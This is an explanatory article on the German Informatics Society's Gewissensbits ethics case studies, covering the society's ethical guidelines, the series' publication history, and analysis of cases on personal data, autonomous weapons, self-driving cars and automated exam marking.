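# Gewissensbits: the German Informatics Society's ethics case studies for computer scientists

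## What the Gewissensbits are and how the series developed

The Gewissensbits are short stories, nearly all fictional, about moral conflicts in computing. Each ends before the main character has decided what to do and is followed by open questions for readers to discuss. Members of the specialist group "Informatik und Ethik" (Computing and Ethics) of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German Informatics Society, have written the cases since 2009. The cases first appeared in the journal *Informatik Spektrum* and, since 2023, have appeared in GI's members' magazine, *.inf*. By July 2026 the series had reached 91 cases, 50 of which are also available in a free book.

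### GI and its Ethical Guidelines

GI is the professional association of computer scientists in Germany. Its 25 founding members set it up in Bonn on 16 September 1969, alongside a meeting at the research ministry. German universities opened their first computer science degree courses the same year. By its fiftieth anniversary, GI had about 20,000 individual and 250 corporate members, according to a Gesellschaft für Informatik (2019) brochure.

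GI took up ethics late, after an internal quarrel. Wolfgang Coy, an emeritus professor of computer science at the Humboldt University in Berlin who has co-written cases since the first one, described this history in *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?* ("No problem! All clear, right?") (Coy, 2018). He recalled that during the dispute of the early 1980s over stationing new NATO missiles in West Germany, GI's governing board declared that ethical questions of computing were not its business. Critics responded in 1984 by founding the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility (FIfF), though most of them stayed in GI. Three years later the board gave way to the wishes of some members and set up a working group on computing and responsibility. The group's paper led to the first Ethical Guidelines (Ethische Leitlinien) in 1994. GI asked its members whether they agreed, and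 by Coy's recollection hundreds replied in favour and perhaps 20 against. The guidelines were revised in 2004 and again in the current version, dated 29 June 2018. An online discussion of that version drew 150 contributions, and the board then spent a whole evening on the text.

In that version, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2018) addresses its members and also everyone who designs, makes, runs or uses IT systems. A preamble ties the guidelines to the values behind the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Twelve short articles then cover topics such as technical competence, knowledge of the law, working conditions, teaching and research.

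Article 9, on civil courage, is the most demanding of them. GI members should stand up for human dignity even when laws, contracts or other norms do not require it, or when they stand in the way. They should also do so when their duties to a client conflict with their responsibility towards other people affected by a system. In justified exceptional cases, this can include pointing out abuses in public.

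The specialist group reads this duty as a very strong one. In *Gewissensbisse*, the group's second book of cases, Class, Coy and colleagues (2023) write that under the guidelines moral judgement is the highest standard, and professionals must draw attention to abuses at work even if legal agreements stand against it. The 2018 wording is a little more careful. The preamble requires members to raise the matter when state, social or private norms contradict the values of the guidelines. Article 9 allows them to go public in exceptional cases, but the guidelines contain no test for when a case is exceptional enough. A programmer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and then finds something wrong therefore has a clear duty to speak up, but must judge whom to tell and whether that may include a newspaper.

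GI also has little means of backing up the duty. As Coy pointed out, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large American society, makes its members sign up to its code when they join, and the British Computer Society can expel people, which at least in the past shut them out of certain public-sector jobs. GI cannot do the same. Its members commit themselves in the preamble to keeping the guidelines, but under Article 12 the association only encourages them to do so and tries to mediate in conflicts. The article includes no penalty for members who ignore the guidelines and no promise of support for those who lose a job for following them.

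So the guidelines leave a great deal to individual judgement. The preamble rules out any final set of instructions for moral conduct, and Coy said the guidelines were never meant as Ten Commandments. Article 4 commits members to developing their ability to judge and to recognising its limits, and the cases are a way of practising this. The specialist group took shape over the years in which GI wrote and rewrote the guidelines. In 2009, under the leadership of Debora Weber-Wulff, a professor of media informatics in Berlin, it turned from drafting principles to getting people to argue about conflicts. GI also has a shorter guide for computing professionals, the Ethical Compass (Ethischer Kompass), which the group recommends as an introduction when teachers use the cases in class.

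### The name and the form of a case

The column's name is a pun on "Gewissensbisse", the ordinary German word for pangs of conscience (literally "bites of conscience"), with "bits" in place of "bites". The group's two books keep the normal spelling. The column's title has also included a question. GI's digital library lists the April 2019 instalment, by Kurz and Rehak (2019), under *Gewissensbits – wie würden Sie urteilen?*, which adds "how would you judge?", using the polite form of "you". The verb "urteilen" shares its root with "Urteilsfähigkeit", the ability to judge, which is the heading of Article 4.

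"Plagiat und Datenschutz" (Plagiarism and Data Protection), which Weber-Wulff and Coy published in early 2010, shows how a case works. It filled one page of the journal, and the full text is on the Gewissensbits website.

Chris, a student, is sitting in the cafeteria after weeks of work on a term paper for Professor Laub. At the next table Karsten, from the same year, is entertaining his friends with the story of how he got his paper. He says he found two essays on his topic at an online exchange for term papers, bought one that had earned a 1.0 (the best mark in the German system), reformatted it, put his name on it and handed it in that morning, which left his night free for a club. Chris is annoyed but feels she can hardly object, since she was not part of the conversation. At the start of the next semester Professor Laub posts the marks on a noticeboard by student number instead of name,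 but everyone in the year knows whose number is whose. Chris is pleased with her 2.0. She hesitates, then looks up Karsten's number and sees that he got a 1.3.

Now she is furious and wonders whether to go to Professor Laub, confront Karsten, or ask the student council for advice. The story ends with her sighing that the honest one is always the fool.

Seven sets of questions follow the story. Readers first have to explain why it is a problem at all that Karsten handed in somebody else's work. They then consider whether the professor has an ethical duty to check every paper for plagiarism, or whether constant checking puts all students under general suspicion. Weber-Wulff and Coy ask whether Chris has any room to act and whether she has a duty to act. They also ask whether it was defensible for her to listen in, whether she was allowed to look up a mark that was poorly concealed on the noticeboard,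 and whether the professor was allowed to post the marks in that form. The last two questions are about how different disciplines judge plagiarism and whether there are areas where people accept it.

Most readers will side with Chris at first. The questions make that harder, because Chris has the best claim to be angry but has also eavesdropped and pried. She knows about the 1.3 only because of a lapse by the professor she might complain to.

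Weber-Wulff and Coy preface the questions by noting that the scenario raises ethical questions as well as legal ones about copyright, fraud and data protection, and they ask readers to separate the two as far as possible. The qualification is sensible, because the two only partly separate in this story, and a group that settles the legal side first will have answered perhaps half of the questions. Karsten paid for his essay, so its author may have no complaint about copyright, but he still deceived his professor and gained an advantage over everyone who did the work. The noticeboard is closer to the reverse case. Professor Laub used numbers and presumably meant no harm, but the list may well have broken data protection rules. Chris overheard a loud conversation and read a public notice, which is hard to describe as an offence, although she had qualms about it herself.

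Later cases follow the same pattern at greater length. Those in the 2023 book run from about two to seven pages, and some have a larger cast, often colleagues in one team who disagree. On principle, the authors give no model answers. A few texts on the website depart from the fictional form, including a scenario about an Icelandic genetics company that Weber-Wulff wrote in English for a 2010 workshop and labelled "a real case".

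### From a book to a column, and from one magazine to another

The cases began as a book, *Gewissensbisse. Ethische Probleme der Informatik* (Pangs of Conscience: Ethical Problems of Computing), which the Bielefeld publisher transcript released in 2009. Weber-Wulff, Coy, Christina B. Class, Constanze Kurz and David Zellhöfer wrote it, and it dealt with biometrics, data protection and intellectual property. In August of that year, the same five signed the first column in *Informatik Spektrum*, a case on biometrics.

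The first eight columns, up to October 2010, all present cases that also appear in the 2009 collection, according to the cross-references in the Gewissensbits website's list of instalments. "Plagiat und Datenschutz", for example, is number 2 in the book. After that, the columns mostly presented new material, and only three, the last of them in October 2012, go back to the first collection.

*Informatik Spektrum* appeared every two months and carried a case in almost every issue. The December 2012 and February 2015 issues had none. The case due in December 2013 appeared in February 2014, so that issue had two. In August 2015, a short piece by Stefan Ullrich, "Auf ein Wort" (A Word With You), ran instead of a case. The journal published 77 cases, written by volunteers, in a little over thirteen years.

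Most cases have two or three authors, and only three on the list have a single named author. The group of writers is also fairly small. Weber-Wulff is named on 32 cases and Class on 28, and at least one of them contributed to 49, more than half of the total. Readers can comment on the cases on the website, where for years new cases appeared with a delay. When a reader complained in 2022 that the June case was still not online, Weber-Wulff replied that she posted each case only after the publisher had released the next issue. The site also has Lillian M. Banks's English translations of several cases, including Weber-Wulff and Class's *Scenario: Planning*.

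The column left *Informatik Spektrum* because GI itself was leaving the journal, which it had launched with the publisher Springer in 1978. Regitz, Ludwig and Pagel (2022) announced the split in *Editorial* in late 2022. GI wanted to develop from a purely scientific society into one for everybody interested in computing, and to publish a magazine for its members. Springer would continue the journal. In the December issue, Class, Coy and colleagues (2022) said goodbye in a three-page article, *13 Jahre Gewissensbits* ("13 Years of Gewissensbits"), subtitled "Wir ziehen um!" (We are moving!).

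The series then moved to the magazine *.inf*, whose first issue, in March 2023, included a case. The magazine comes out less often, so the series slowed from about six cases a year to four in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two more appeared in March and July 2026. The July case is "Gut gemeint" (Well Meant) by Class and Gudrun Schiedermeier, which a mailing list of the Gesellschaft für Informatik announced on 3 July. This makes 14 cases in *.inf* and 91 in total, counting two 2019 columns that have no title on the list but not Ullrich's short piece or the farewell article. The magazine printed two cases between September and December in each of the three previous years, so the total for 2026 may end up slightly higher.

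### The book of 2023

Coy said in his 2018 speech that the cases collected on the website warranted a second book. It appeared in June 2023, again from the publisher transcript, as *Gewissensbisse – Fallbeispiele zu ethischen Problemen der Informatik* (Pangs of Conscience: Case Studies on Ethical Problems of Computing). The same eight people who had signed the farewell article edited it. Class, Coy, Kurz and Weber-Wulff were in the first team, and Otto Obert, Rainer Rehak, Carsten Trinitis and Ullrich had joined since. Most work or have worked at universities and research institutes, but Obert runs a company, and Kurz is a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association.

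The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, paid for open-access publication. GI also contributed money, and the Chaos Computer Club provided the editors with collaborative writing software. The book is under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), so anyone may copy, change and share the cases, even commercially, as long as they name the source. Teachers can therefore shorten a case or move it to a different setting without asking permission.

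The book has 50 cases in alphabetical order of title, which is no help to someone looking for a topic. An index makes up for it by sorting them into twelve keyword groups:

- assistance and robotics
- big data, measuring and rating
- data protection and privacy
- developing, testing and auditing
- research, education and teaching
- IT security and public safety
- AI and automated decisions
- politics, society and democracy
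- smartphones and mobile devices
- administration and organisation
- weapons, war and violence
- business

A case can belong to several groups, and one about a health office during the pandemic is in four. The appendix reprints Coy's speech and the Ethical Compass, along with texts from other bodies, including the Chaos Computer Club's hacker ethics and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

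All but one of the 50 titles match columns in *Informatik Spektrum*. The exception, "Statistische Irrungen" (Statistical Aberrations), is probably one of the two untitled columns from 2019. The selection runs from August 2010 to August 2021, so the book has nothing from the journal's last year and none of the cases from *.inf*. Of the eleven columns that share a case with the first collection, published in 2009, the book includes only "Anonymizer".

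The editors, Class and colleagues, added keywords and lightly adjusted the language of some texts. They otherwise printed the original versions, keeping the authors' different spellings of gender-inclusive forms. Each case includes the issue in which it first appeared. The date is worth checking before a discussion, since a story from 2010 describes the technology of that time.

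## Cases about personal data: consent, secrecy and secondary use

The specialist group has kept returning to data protection since the 2009 book. The main character in these cases is usually someone who works with the data, such as a doctor, a programmer or a database administrator. The people the data describe often barely appear, so readers have to work out what those people agreed to and what they could lose.

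### A health office and its fax machine

"Analog-/Digital-Graben" (The Analogue/Digital Divide), by Weber-Wulff and Ullrich, takes place in a German public health office during the Covid pandemic. It first appeared in October 2020 and is the opening case in the 2023 book by Class and colleagues.

Matthias is a doctor who joined the public health service out of idealism. His partner Melanie is a well-paid software engineer who specialises in improving processes. Matthias spends hours in protective clothing taking samples, but the office takes days and sometimes weeks to process the results, even though the laboratories work in three shifts and finish a test within hours. One evening, over a glass of wine, Melanie asks him why. He hesitates because his superior keeps telling him not to discuss what happens in the office with anyone outside it. She says she isn't interested in anyone's test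 result and only wants to understand the workflow, so he tells her.

Staff fill in the forms by hand, in blue ink so that nobody confuses an original with a black-and-white copy. Each laboratory has its own forms, and the office keeps switching laboratories to spread the work. The laboratory types everything into its own system, adds the result and faxes it back, since nobody is supposed to send personal data over the internet. A computer at the office saves each fax, several thousand a day, as "Telefax.pdf" with a number. An employee opens each file, finds the reference number and the result, renames the file and moves it to the right folder. Sometimes this goes wrong and the office has to ask the laboratory again. The computer must stay offline because its operating system is so old.

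Melanie suggests buying a modern fax machine from an electronics shop. It can forward files to the staff's PCs, even when they work from home, and text-recognition software can sort the results. She says machines make no mistakes. Matthias explains that all equipment has to go through the procurement office and the IT department. It needs separate checks for data protection and medical safety, and the staff have to be trained, so the process takes at least six months. Melanie then offers to buy a machine with him and set it up over the weekend for free. Matthias is tempted but unsure when the story ends.

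The best reason to accept is that the delay probably leads to more infections. Someone who waits a week for a positive result may infect others in the meantime, and the office cannot warn contacts it does not yet know about. Melanie has found a bottleneck and can remove it cheaply, whereas a six-month procurement process could outlast the wave of infections. The existing procedure is not safe either, since it already misfiles results.

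The best reason to refuse is that thousands of people a day gave their samples to a public authority, not to the partner of one of its doctors. Melanie would probably have to look at real results to test her set-up. The new machine would send medical data to PCs in private homes, using a configuration that nobody at the office has checked or could repair if it failed on Monday. She is also wrong about mistakes, because text recognition can misread a poor fax, and a positive result in the negative folder could leave an infected person believing they are healthy. A tired employee can make the same error, but software may repeat it across a whole day's files before anyone notices. Checks exist to catch such problems, though Matthias cannot name them properly.

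Refusing seems the better choice, though not mainly because of the office's secrecy rule. Matthias told Melanie about a workflow, not about any patient, and Weber-Wulff and Ullrich ask whether such general procedures need to be secret at all. Installing the machine would be far more serious, because it would put patients' data at risk. Matthias could instead take Melanie's diagnosis to his superior and press for an emergency purchase, but he would have to admit that he had talked, so the rule discourages the most responsible course open to him.

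Weber-Wulff and Ullrich add further facts in their questions. Matthias volunteered for the extra work, which leaves him less time with Melanie. She therefore has a private interest in a faster office, besides wanting him to find out quickly if he catches the virus. That does not make her offer wrong, but it is a reason for somebody else to assess it. Weber-Wulff and Ullrich also write that laboratories in most cities report only positive results to the health office. In that case there would be far fewer faxes and no need to sort them by result, so much of Melanie's system would be unnecessary. However, each remaining fax would concern an infected person, so delays and leaks would be more harmful, and the office could not tell a lost fax from a negative test.

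### A privacy tool with criminal users

In "Anonymizer", which Class and Zellhöfer published in August 2010, the main character is the one under observation. Paula has just started her first job, as a research associate at a university. Mr Rasch from the computing centre comes to her office with a man he does not introduce, closes the door and asks her about Tor.

Tor is free software that sends each data packet through several routers and encrypts the routing information, which makes it very hard to trace who is visiting which website. American developers created it in cooperation with the US Navy. Rasch has log files showing that Paula uses it. He tells her that only two other people at the university use it, and that one of them, a former fellow student of hers, has probably used it to commit a crime.

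Paula openly explains that she covers Tor in a seminar on censorship and freedom of expression and wants first-hand experience of it. She also uses it to keep her hobbies and interests from commercial data collectors. The men hand her the network's terms of use, which prohibit unapproved programs. She knows the terms well because she signed them as a student and helped revise them when few people had heard of Tor. Rasch urges her to stop using the program and to stop discussing it in class, warning that otherwise there would soon be "anarchy".

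Class and Zellhöfer ask whether misuse by some people is a reason to reject the software altogether. Put that broadly, the argument would also rule out telephones and rental cars. Rasch would have a better case if most users on his network were criminals, but he has one suspect among three people, which is too few to show anything. They also ask whether Paula needs Tor at all, since she lives in a democracy and can say what she thinks. One answer, which their questions leave out, is that Tor's anonymity depends on having many ordinary users. If only dissidents and criminals used Tor, using it would be enough to make someone a suspect, which is roughly what has happened to Paula. Her harmless browsing helps to hide people in less free countries.

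The ban on unapproved programs gives Rasch some basis for telling Paula to stop using Tor, although she could reasonably ask for approval. The ban gives him no authority over her seminar, and the German constitution protects freedom of research and teaching. Class and Zellhöfer ask whether he tried to intimidate her, and the closed door and the unnamed visitor suggest that he did. They also ask whether she should quietly switch to another anonymiser, which might spare her an argument but would presumably break the same rule.

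None of their questions deals with how Rasch himself handles personal data, and a discussion group could usefully add one. He has gone through records of Paula's internet use and told her enough about the suspect that she can probably guess the name.

### Data with a second purpose

Rasch's logs presumably exist to keep the network running, but he uses them to find out who values privacy. This is a small example of secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Weber-Wulff addressed secondary use directly in two English-language scenarios on the Gewissensbits website. She wrote them in 2010 for a workshop in a master's programme in computational neuroscience at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital.

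"Personal Health Records" describes a fictional company, Health & More, that compiles a complete medical history for each customer, including medicines, test results, family history and readings from fitness trackers. It charges very little and covers its costs by selling data to medical researchers, health care providers and marketers. Inge, a customer whose mother and aunt both died of breast cancer, has a mammogram every year. When she starts a new job, its health plan excludes breast cancer from her coverage unless she pays a very high extra fee. She learns that the plan's provider buys data from Health & More, but she cannot find out why the provider turned her down.

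Weber-Wulff describes the data as "de-anonymized", which literally means that Health & More sells records with the names attached or restored. If she meant "anonymised", the provider would have had to identify Inge some other way. In either case, Inge's health screening may well have counted against her, but the link between the sale and the refusal is only a suspicion, and she has no way to check it.

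Weber-Wulff labelled one scenario, "Genetic Data", a real case. In her account, a company founded in Iceland in 1996 looked for genetic markers of diseases and later stored data on the country's 300,000 inhabitants, many of whom are related. The government gave it access to all health records, and a tax number made these easy to link with other information. Icelanders lined up to donate their DNA, and the company found markers for diabetes and some cancers. After the economic crash of 2008, the company went bankrupt and began selling its assets. It was also in a legal dispute with five former researchers, who had moved to the United States with copies of the data because they feared losing their work on cancer.

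The unnamed company is recognisably deCODE genetics in Reykjavik, though Weber-Wulff simplifies its history. For example, deCODE never completed the planned national database of health records. Groups would need to check the details before using the scenario as a factual account.

"Freiwillige DNA-Sammlung" (Voluntary DNA Collection), which Weber-Wulff wrote with Kurz in 2019, resembles the Icelandic story but takes place in Germany. Rita, a bioinformatician, has recently joined Wissenscode, a company that wants DNA samples from 200,000 people in a region where many families have lived for generations. The company promises medical breakthroughs in a colourful brochure. A local charity will collect the samples door to door within a week and receive five euros for each, up to a million euros in all. Politicians and most of the press are enthusiastic.

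Rita notices that nobody at Wissenscode is preparing to analyse the samples, although this would be the largest analysis the company has ever done. There are rumours that the company will be sold, and she wonders whether the DNA is meant to make it more attractive to a buyer. But there have always been such rumours, and she has no proof.

The fourth story of this kind, "Smarte Armbänder" (Smart Wristbands), by Kurz and Ullrich, dates from 2018. Vicky leads a hardware team that has built wristbands for a chain of rehabilitation clinics. The wristbands open doors for adult patients and vibrate when it is time to take medication. Through Ferdinand, a pastor she knows, Vicky wins a contract with an operator of church schools and childcare centres. The firm decides to put the same chips in the collars of the children's uniforms to open doors and give pupils with limited mobility access to the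 lifts. Six weeks before the first school starts using the system, Ferdinand angrily accuses her of a breach of trust. Vicky then learns from a colleague that the software team has sold the client a system that tracks every child throughout the buildings, with an optional extra that reports the child's whereabouts to parents' or teachers' phones.

### Who consents, who else is affected and who can withdraw

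Inge chose to open her account, but Weber-Wulff doesn't say what Health & More told her about selling data. The Icelanders who lined up chose to give their DNA, but the government released the health records, including those of people who had not taken part. In Rita's story everyone can refuse, though refusing is awkward when a charity worker is at the door and the company insists that everybody must want such research. Those who say yes are agreeing to medical research. If Wissenscode really wants the samples to raise its sale price, they have not agreed to that use, even if they gave their DNA freely.

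In the case about schoolchildren, Kurz and Ullrich ask whether parental consent would change the assessment, and whether the firm could activate tracking only for children whose parents want it. Activating it selectively would respect the wishes of parents who object, but it would not help a child who objects when the parents agree. None of the questions is about the children's own consent.

Consent is an even weaker safeguard when one person's data reveal something about another. In the Icelandic case, a woman went to court to stop the disclosure of information about her dead father, because she shared half of his genetic markers, and the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. Weber-Wulff and Kurz set their German story in a region of long-settled families, which makes the samples more useful for research into inherited diseases. It also means that a resident who refuses to give a sample may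 have a sister or cousin who gives one, and that sample could reveal something about the resident's genes.

The same problem arises with health insurance records in "Sensible Gesundheitsdaten" (Sensitive Health Data), a 2010 case that Class and colleagues also reprint. A call-centre worker at a health insurer looks up her ex-husband's file and learns that his new wife has had a miscarriage and that their child is seriously ill. Ullrich and Kurz end by asking whether the incident directly affects people the story does not mention.

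Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it in all four stories about secondary use. Inge can close her account, but that will not bring back data that Health & More has already sold. The Icelandic woman won her case, but an Icelandic judgment offers limited help against copies in America, and nobody can change their genome after a leak. A buyer of Wissenscode might have different plans from those in the brochure. A clinic patient could presumably take off a wristband, but a pupil has to wear the uniform. The uniform's chip is attached with Velcro so that parents can wash the clothes, but the doors might not open for a child who removed it.

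This leaves much to employees who know what is going on. Rita has only a suspicion, and Weber-Wulff and Kurz ask whether she may snoop around the company and whether she has any right to decide what the donors would want to know. Vicky knows what the software does, but she built only the hardware. Kurz and Ullrich ask whether she can leave it at that, and whether restricting tracking to justified exceptions would be enough. Her case for speaking up is stronger than Rita's, because she has more than a suspicion and there are still a few weeks in which to stop the software.

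Hank, in "Faites vos jeux" (Place Your Bets), a 2017 case by Benjamin Kees and Ullrich, is the database administrator for a games website. His employer is about to sell itself to a data broker, along with years of records of how quickly each player reacts. An auditor has found the collection lawful under the terms of use. The buyer will not have to change those terms, so the players may never notice. Hank experiments with the data and is shocked by how easily he can manipulate different types of player into buying things. Against instructions, he spends a night replacing the customer numbers in the behavioural records and backups with pseudonyms. He does not ask the players before experimenting on them or before protecting them. He also keeps a private USB stick with the key that would reverse the change.

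Class introduced the July 2026 case, "Gut gemeint" (Well Meant), to GI members in *inf14 ist veröffentlicht mit neuem Gewissensbits und weiteren Beiträgen aus dem FB* (".inf14 Is Out, with a New Gewissensbits and Other Contributions from the Division"). She wrote that finding and closing security gaps early sounds responsible, but raised the question of what happens if customer data and source code end up in external AI systems without anyone having asked. She presents the case as an example of how well-meant security measures can create new risks and new questions of responsibility. The case of Melanie's fax machine raised a similar difficulty six years earlier, since Melanie also meant well and the people whose data she would have exposed had no say in it.

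## Cases about automated systems: who decides and who is responsible

Responsibility is harder to assign in the cases about automated systems than in the case of Hank, who clearly altered his employer's database himself. A weapon may fire or a car may hit a child without anyone having chosen that outcome at that moment, and the people who built the system can each blame someone else.

### Calculating and deciding

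In the introduction to the 2023 book, Class and colleagues hold that computers never decide anything. They begin with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It mostly turned the user's own sentences into questions, but people imagined they could talk to a computer as they would to a person. This shocked Weizenbaum, who concluded that even an educated public will credit a technology it does not understand with hugely exaggerated abilities. Class and colleagues add that such beliefs affect humanity at least as much as the technology itself does.

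People often say that a computer "decides about life and death", which describes a machine as if it were a person. Class and colleagues argue that a program calculates a result from certain inputs, and a person then interprets the result and decides. They complain that computer science too often ignores the difference between calculating and deciding, and they connect this with a much older dream of calculating the whole of life. More than three hundred years ago, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz wanted people who disagreed to sit down and calculate who was right.

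The argument holds only if somebody interprets the result before anything happens. A person read every reply from ELIZA, but nobody interprets the result when a cash machine refuses a card at midnight. Class and colleagues could answer that people at the bank wrote the rule and remain responsible for it. That is reasonable, but it means people made the decision before the calculation rather than after it. One of the cases in their own book shows why this order matters.

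### A weapon that fires by itself

"Assistenzsystem als Killbot?" (An Assistance System as a Killbot?), by Kurz and Weber-Wulff, dates from February 2018. In it, Ansgar has just started full-time at an arms company where he wrote his master's thesis. He does not particularly like the military, but the work is interesting and he wants to pay off his student debts. The company makes armed tracked vehicles and programs them to repel enemy vehicles and avoid civilians and animals.

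Ansgar has spent months working with two older colleagues, Sabine and Ingo, on software that recognises objects in sensor data. It identifies predefined types of object and separates them from anything it cannot classify with very high probability. At night it recognises objects far better than people do. For now it assists soldiers, who read its results in real time and decide whether to fire. The company also sells versions to civilian customers, who bring in much more revenue than the military.

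Then management sends a new specification, asking the team to connect the recognition software directly to the firing mechanism. If the software identifies a target with very high probability and calculates that it is neither a civilian nor an animal, the weapon will fire without a soldier.

Sabine refuses immediately and applies for a transfer to the civilian division. She thinks informing a soldier is very different from building a lethal autonomous weapon system. The most convincing argument for her position is that recognition only establishes what an object is, while a soldier also has to judge whether to shoot at it. The system could correctly recognize an enemy vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender, or one it sees an hour after a ceasefire. A soldier may know about the ceasefire from the radio, but the weapon would fire because its classification was correct, so more accurate recognition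 would not prevent the mistake.

Ingo could imagine continuing. He thinks an honest evaluation of past missions, especially at night, might show that the software does far better than people and protects many more civilians than it harms. If he is right, requiring a person to fire would lead to more deaths. He still wants a lot of research and discussion about when a shot may be automatic. But soldiers could hold fire in all of those missions, so the results don't show what the software would have done alone. Ingo would have to find out how often soldiers overruled it and whether they were right to, and at night there may be nobody to check what was really there. Kurz and Weber-Wulff ask how anyone could test the method in real operations at all.

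Ansgar finds his colleagues old-fashioned. He expects software to make countless real-time decisions in future and says nobody can turn back the clock, but this prediction doesn't justify the change. His better argument is that soldiers can see no more at night than the sensors can, and already rely on the results. Someone who has only the screen to go by may be confirming whatever it shows. If so, the assistance system Sabine was content to build has already replaced much of the human judgement she wants to protect. She could reply that this is a reason to give soldiers more information rather than remove them from the decision.

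Better-than-human recognition therefore does not settle the matter, and low error rates can also be misleading. In "Statistische Irrungen", Class and Ullrich describe a trial of face recognition at an airport. Actors posing as wanted people go through security 1,500 times, and the system misses them 8 times. It also raises 183 false alarms among 163,847 passengers, a rate of 0.11 per cent, so 1,492 of its 1,675 alarms are correct, or 89 per cent. But real fugitives are much rarer than the actors were. If one passenger in 100,000 were wanted, the system would raise about 110 false alarms for every correct one. Likewise, the share of the weapon's shots that hit the wrong target would depend on how many enemy vehicles come past it. Alex, who helped to develop the airport system, misses his flight because it wrongly picks him out, whereas a mistaken shot could not be put right.

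When no person pulls the trigger, nobody decides about the individual target, but people make more general decisions earlier. The managers choose to offer such a weapon, an officer chooses where to switch it on, and somebody has to define "very high probability" as a number. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the weapon would stop more attackers than with 99.99 per cent, but it would also shoot at more bystanders. Whoever sets the threshold weighs the lives of one group against those of another, without seeing either. Class and colleagues are right that the program does not do this weighing, but wrong to suggest that somebody always interprets the result afterwards.

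Kurz and Weber-Wulff do not keep to the book's distinction. They ask whether it is defensible for AI software to decide about life and death, which is nearly the phrase the introduction rejects. This wording draws attention away from the managers and the officers, and none of their questions deals with either group. They focus on the team and ask whether Ansgar may continue alone with software all three wrote if both colleagues refuse. Sabine's transfer would end her own involvement, but it could leave the project to its least experienced member, who also has debts and a new job to protect. She should at least talk to him before she leaves.

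Keeping a soldier in charge may not work for long either. Class's *inf12 mit den neuen Gewissensbits und weiteren interessanten Beiträgen* (".inf12 with the New Gewissensbits and Other Interesting Contributions") pointed GI members in December 2025 to an article by Karl Hans Bläsius on AI in warfare, which deals with systems that make decisions faster than people can control them. A soldier who has to approve every shot against an opponent using such systems will either be too slow or approve without thinking.

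### A car, a kite and a second accident

In December 2015, Class and Weber-Wulff wrote about a self-driving car called Galene in "Das selbstfahrende Auto" (The Self-Driving Car). Jürgen, one of its engineers, takes it for a quiet trial run the day before its first public drive. He has a permit and sits at the wheel so that he can take over. In the early days he often took over out of nervousness, but he never needed to, and he learned to relax.

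They pass a park where children are shouting and kites are drifting towards the road. Jürgen instinctively reaches for the wheel. Then a child with a kite runs out between two parked cars. Galene, driving at the permitted 30 km/h, hits the child and brakes when its sensors register the impact.

Jürgen is sure that the car drove correctly. A nurse who was driving behind him tells the police that it was too fast, and that she had slowed to well below 30 because of the children, dogs and balls. She has the better argument, because German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake when children are at risk, so keeping to the limit was not enough. Class and Weber-Wulff ask how far algorithms can and should consider what is happening beside the road. They also raise the opposite problem of a car that follows the rules so strictly that others run into it, for example when it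 stops at an amber light on a busy street. A human driver can deal with either situation when it comes up, but Galene's developers have to decide in advance how much caution is enough and when the car may depart from a rule.

Jürgen had a chance to prevent the accident, but he is less to blame than he may seem, because every uneventful trip had taught him to distrust the instinct that was right this time. The better an automated car drives, the less practice its driver gets at taking over, and the harder it becomes for the driver to react. Class and Weber-Wulff point out that airline pilots regularly train to take over from the autopilot, and ask whether drivers will need to do the same.

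Ullrich and Weber-Wulff continued the story in December 2019 with "Unachtsamkeiten" (Careless Moments). The child has recovered, and the company has given him a school work placement. Politicians want annual training for drivers, which the company dislikes because it advertises that people can watch a film in Galene. Renate, who leads the motion recognition group, puts cameras and computers into lamp posts along a Berlin street. The devices detect moving objects well, but the cars have trouble with the signals, partly because of metal and wet leaves.

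Jürgen knows that many of the problems are fundamental, so he welcomes a suggestion to regulate the pedestrians instead. The test street gets a ban on e-scooters, warning signs in German and English, and lights in the kerb that flash red when somebody steps into the road away from a crossing. The system also alerts municipal officers on the spot. The trial prevents many potential accidents. Experts know that this is mainly due to the officers, the scooter ban and the pressure on pedestrians, but the project's backers celebrate a technical success. The company's home town converts all its streets, and the transport ministry subsidises people who trade in their old cars for a Galene.

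In the original column, Ullrich and Weber-Wulff cited an article by M. Novak that describes the invention of "jaywalking", the American term for crossing the road in the wrong place, as a massive shaming campaign. Similarly, a company whose car cannot reliably recognise a child can blame the child for being on the road.

Jürgen has a point when he tells Renate to look at the system as a whole. Kerbs, crossings and fences have always made roads safer without improving the cars, and minor collisions in the town do fall sharply. However, the trial took place on a street full of officers, and a town could hardly afford to police all its streets that way. The drop in minor collisions is also little evidence that children are safer. Renate's team has concluded that hazard recognition is not much better and that a similar accident could happen at any time. She has told only Jürgen, but buyers and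 the town need to know too.

The story stops just before a possible second accident. A boy, Peter, is struggling with his kite near the road while his mother looks at her phone, and a double-parked van blocks the view. Galene pulls out to overtake. Ullrich and Weber-Wulff ask who would be responsible, and suggest Peter, his mother, the van driver, the manufacturer or Renate's team. They don't list the person sitting in Galene, although the driver was one of the candidates in 2015. They also leave out the town and the ministry, which put so many of the cars on the road.

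Part of these stories is now out of date. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and since 2021 German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person supervises them remotely. Driver training can't solve the problem in these vehicles. A remote supervisor may have Jürgen's problem in a worse form, since they have nothing to do for long stretches and no steering wheel to take over.

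### Software that assesses people

Three older cases are about software that assesses what people know, feel or might be about to do. Class and colleagues include all three in the 2023 book. The oldest is "SuperGrade" by Class and Weber-Wulff, from August 2011. The software of that name marks exams, including free-text answers, by comparing each answer with model answers. It uses neural networks, statistics and several measures of distance between texts. For this to work, the model answers have to cover a wide range of correct responses, and students have to use the terms taught in the course. Serious spelling mistakes count against them.

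A university has bought a program called SuperGrade to give applicants credit for what they learned before enrolling. Martina, who works in the university's computing centre, tests it and, with some effort, writes two correct answers that it marks as wrong. Hans, a computer science professor, finds marking tedious and wants to use the program in his regular teaching too. The university has already held a press conference, and the first exams are a week away.

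Class and Weber-Wulff ask whether mistakes in automatic marking are more serious than those of human examiners. In this case they probably are, because applicants who learned programming at work or at home are less likely to know the course's vocabulary than students who attended the lectures. SuperGrade is therefore least reliable for the applicants the university bought it for. A human examiner can recognise a good answer in unfamiliar words, and the candidate can ask the examiner to explain the mark.

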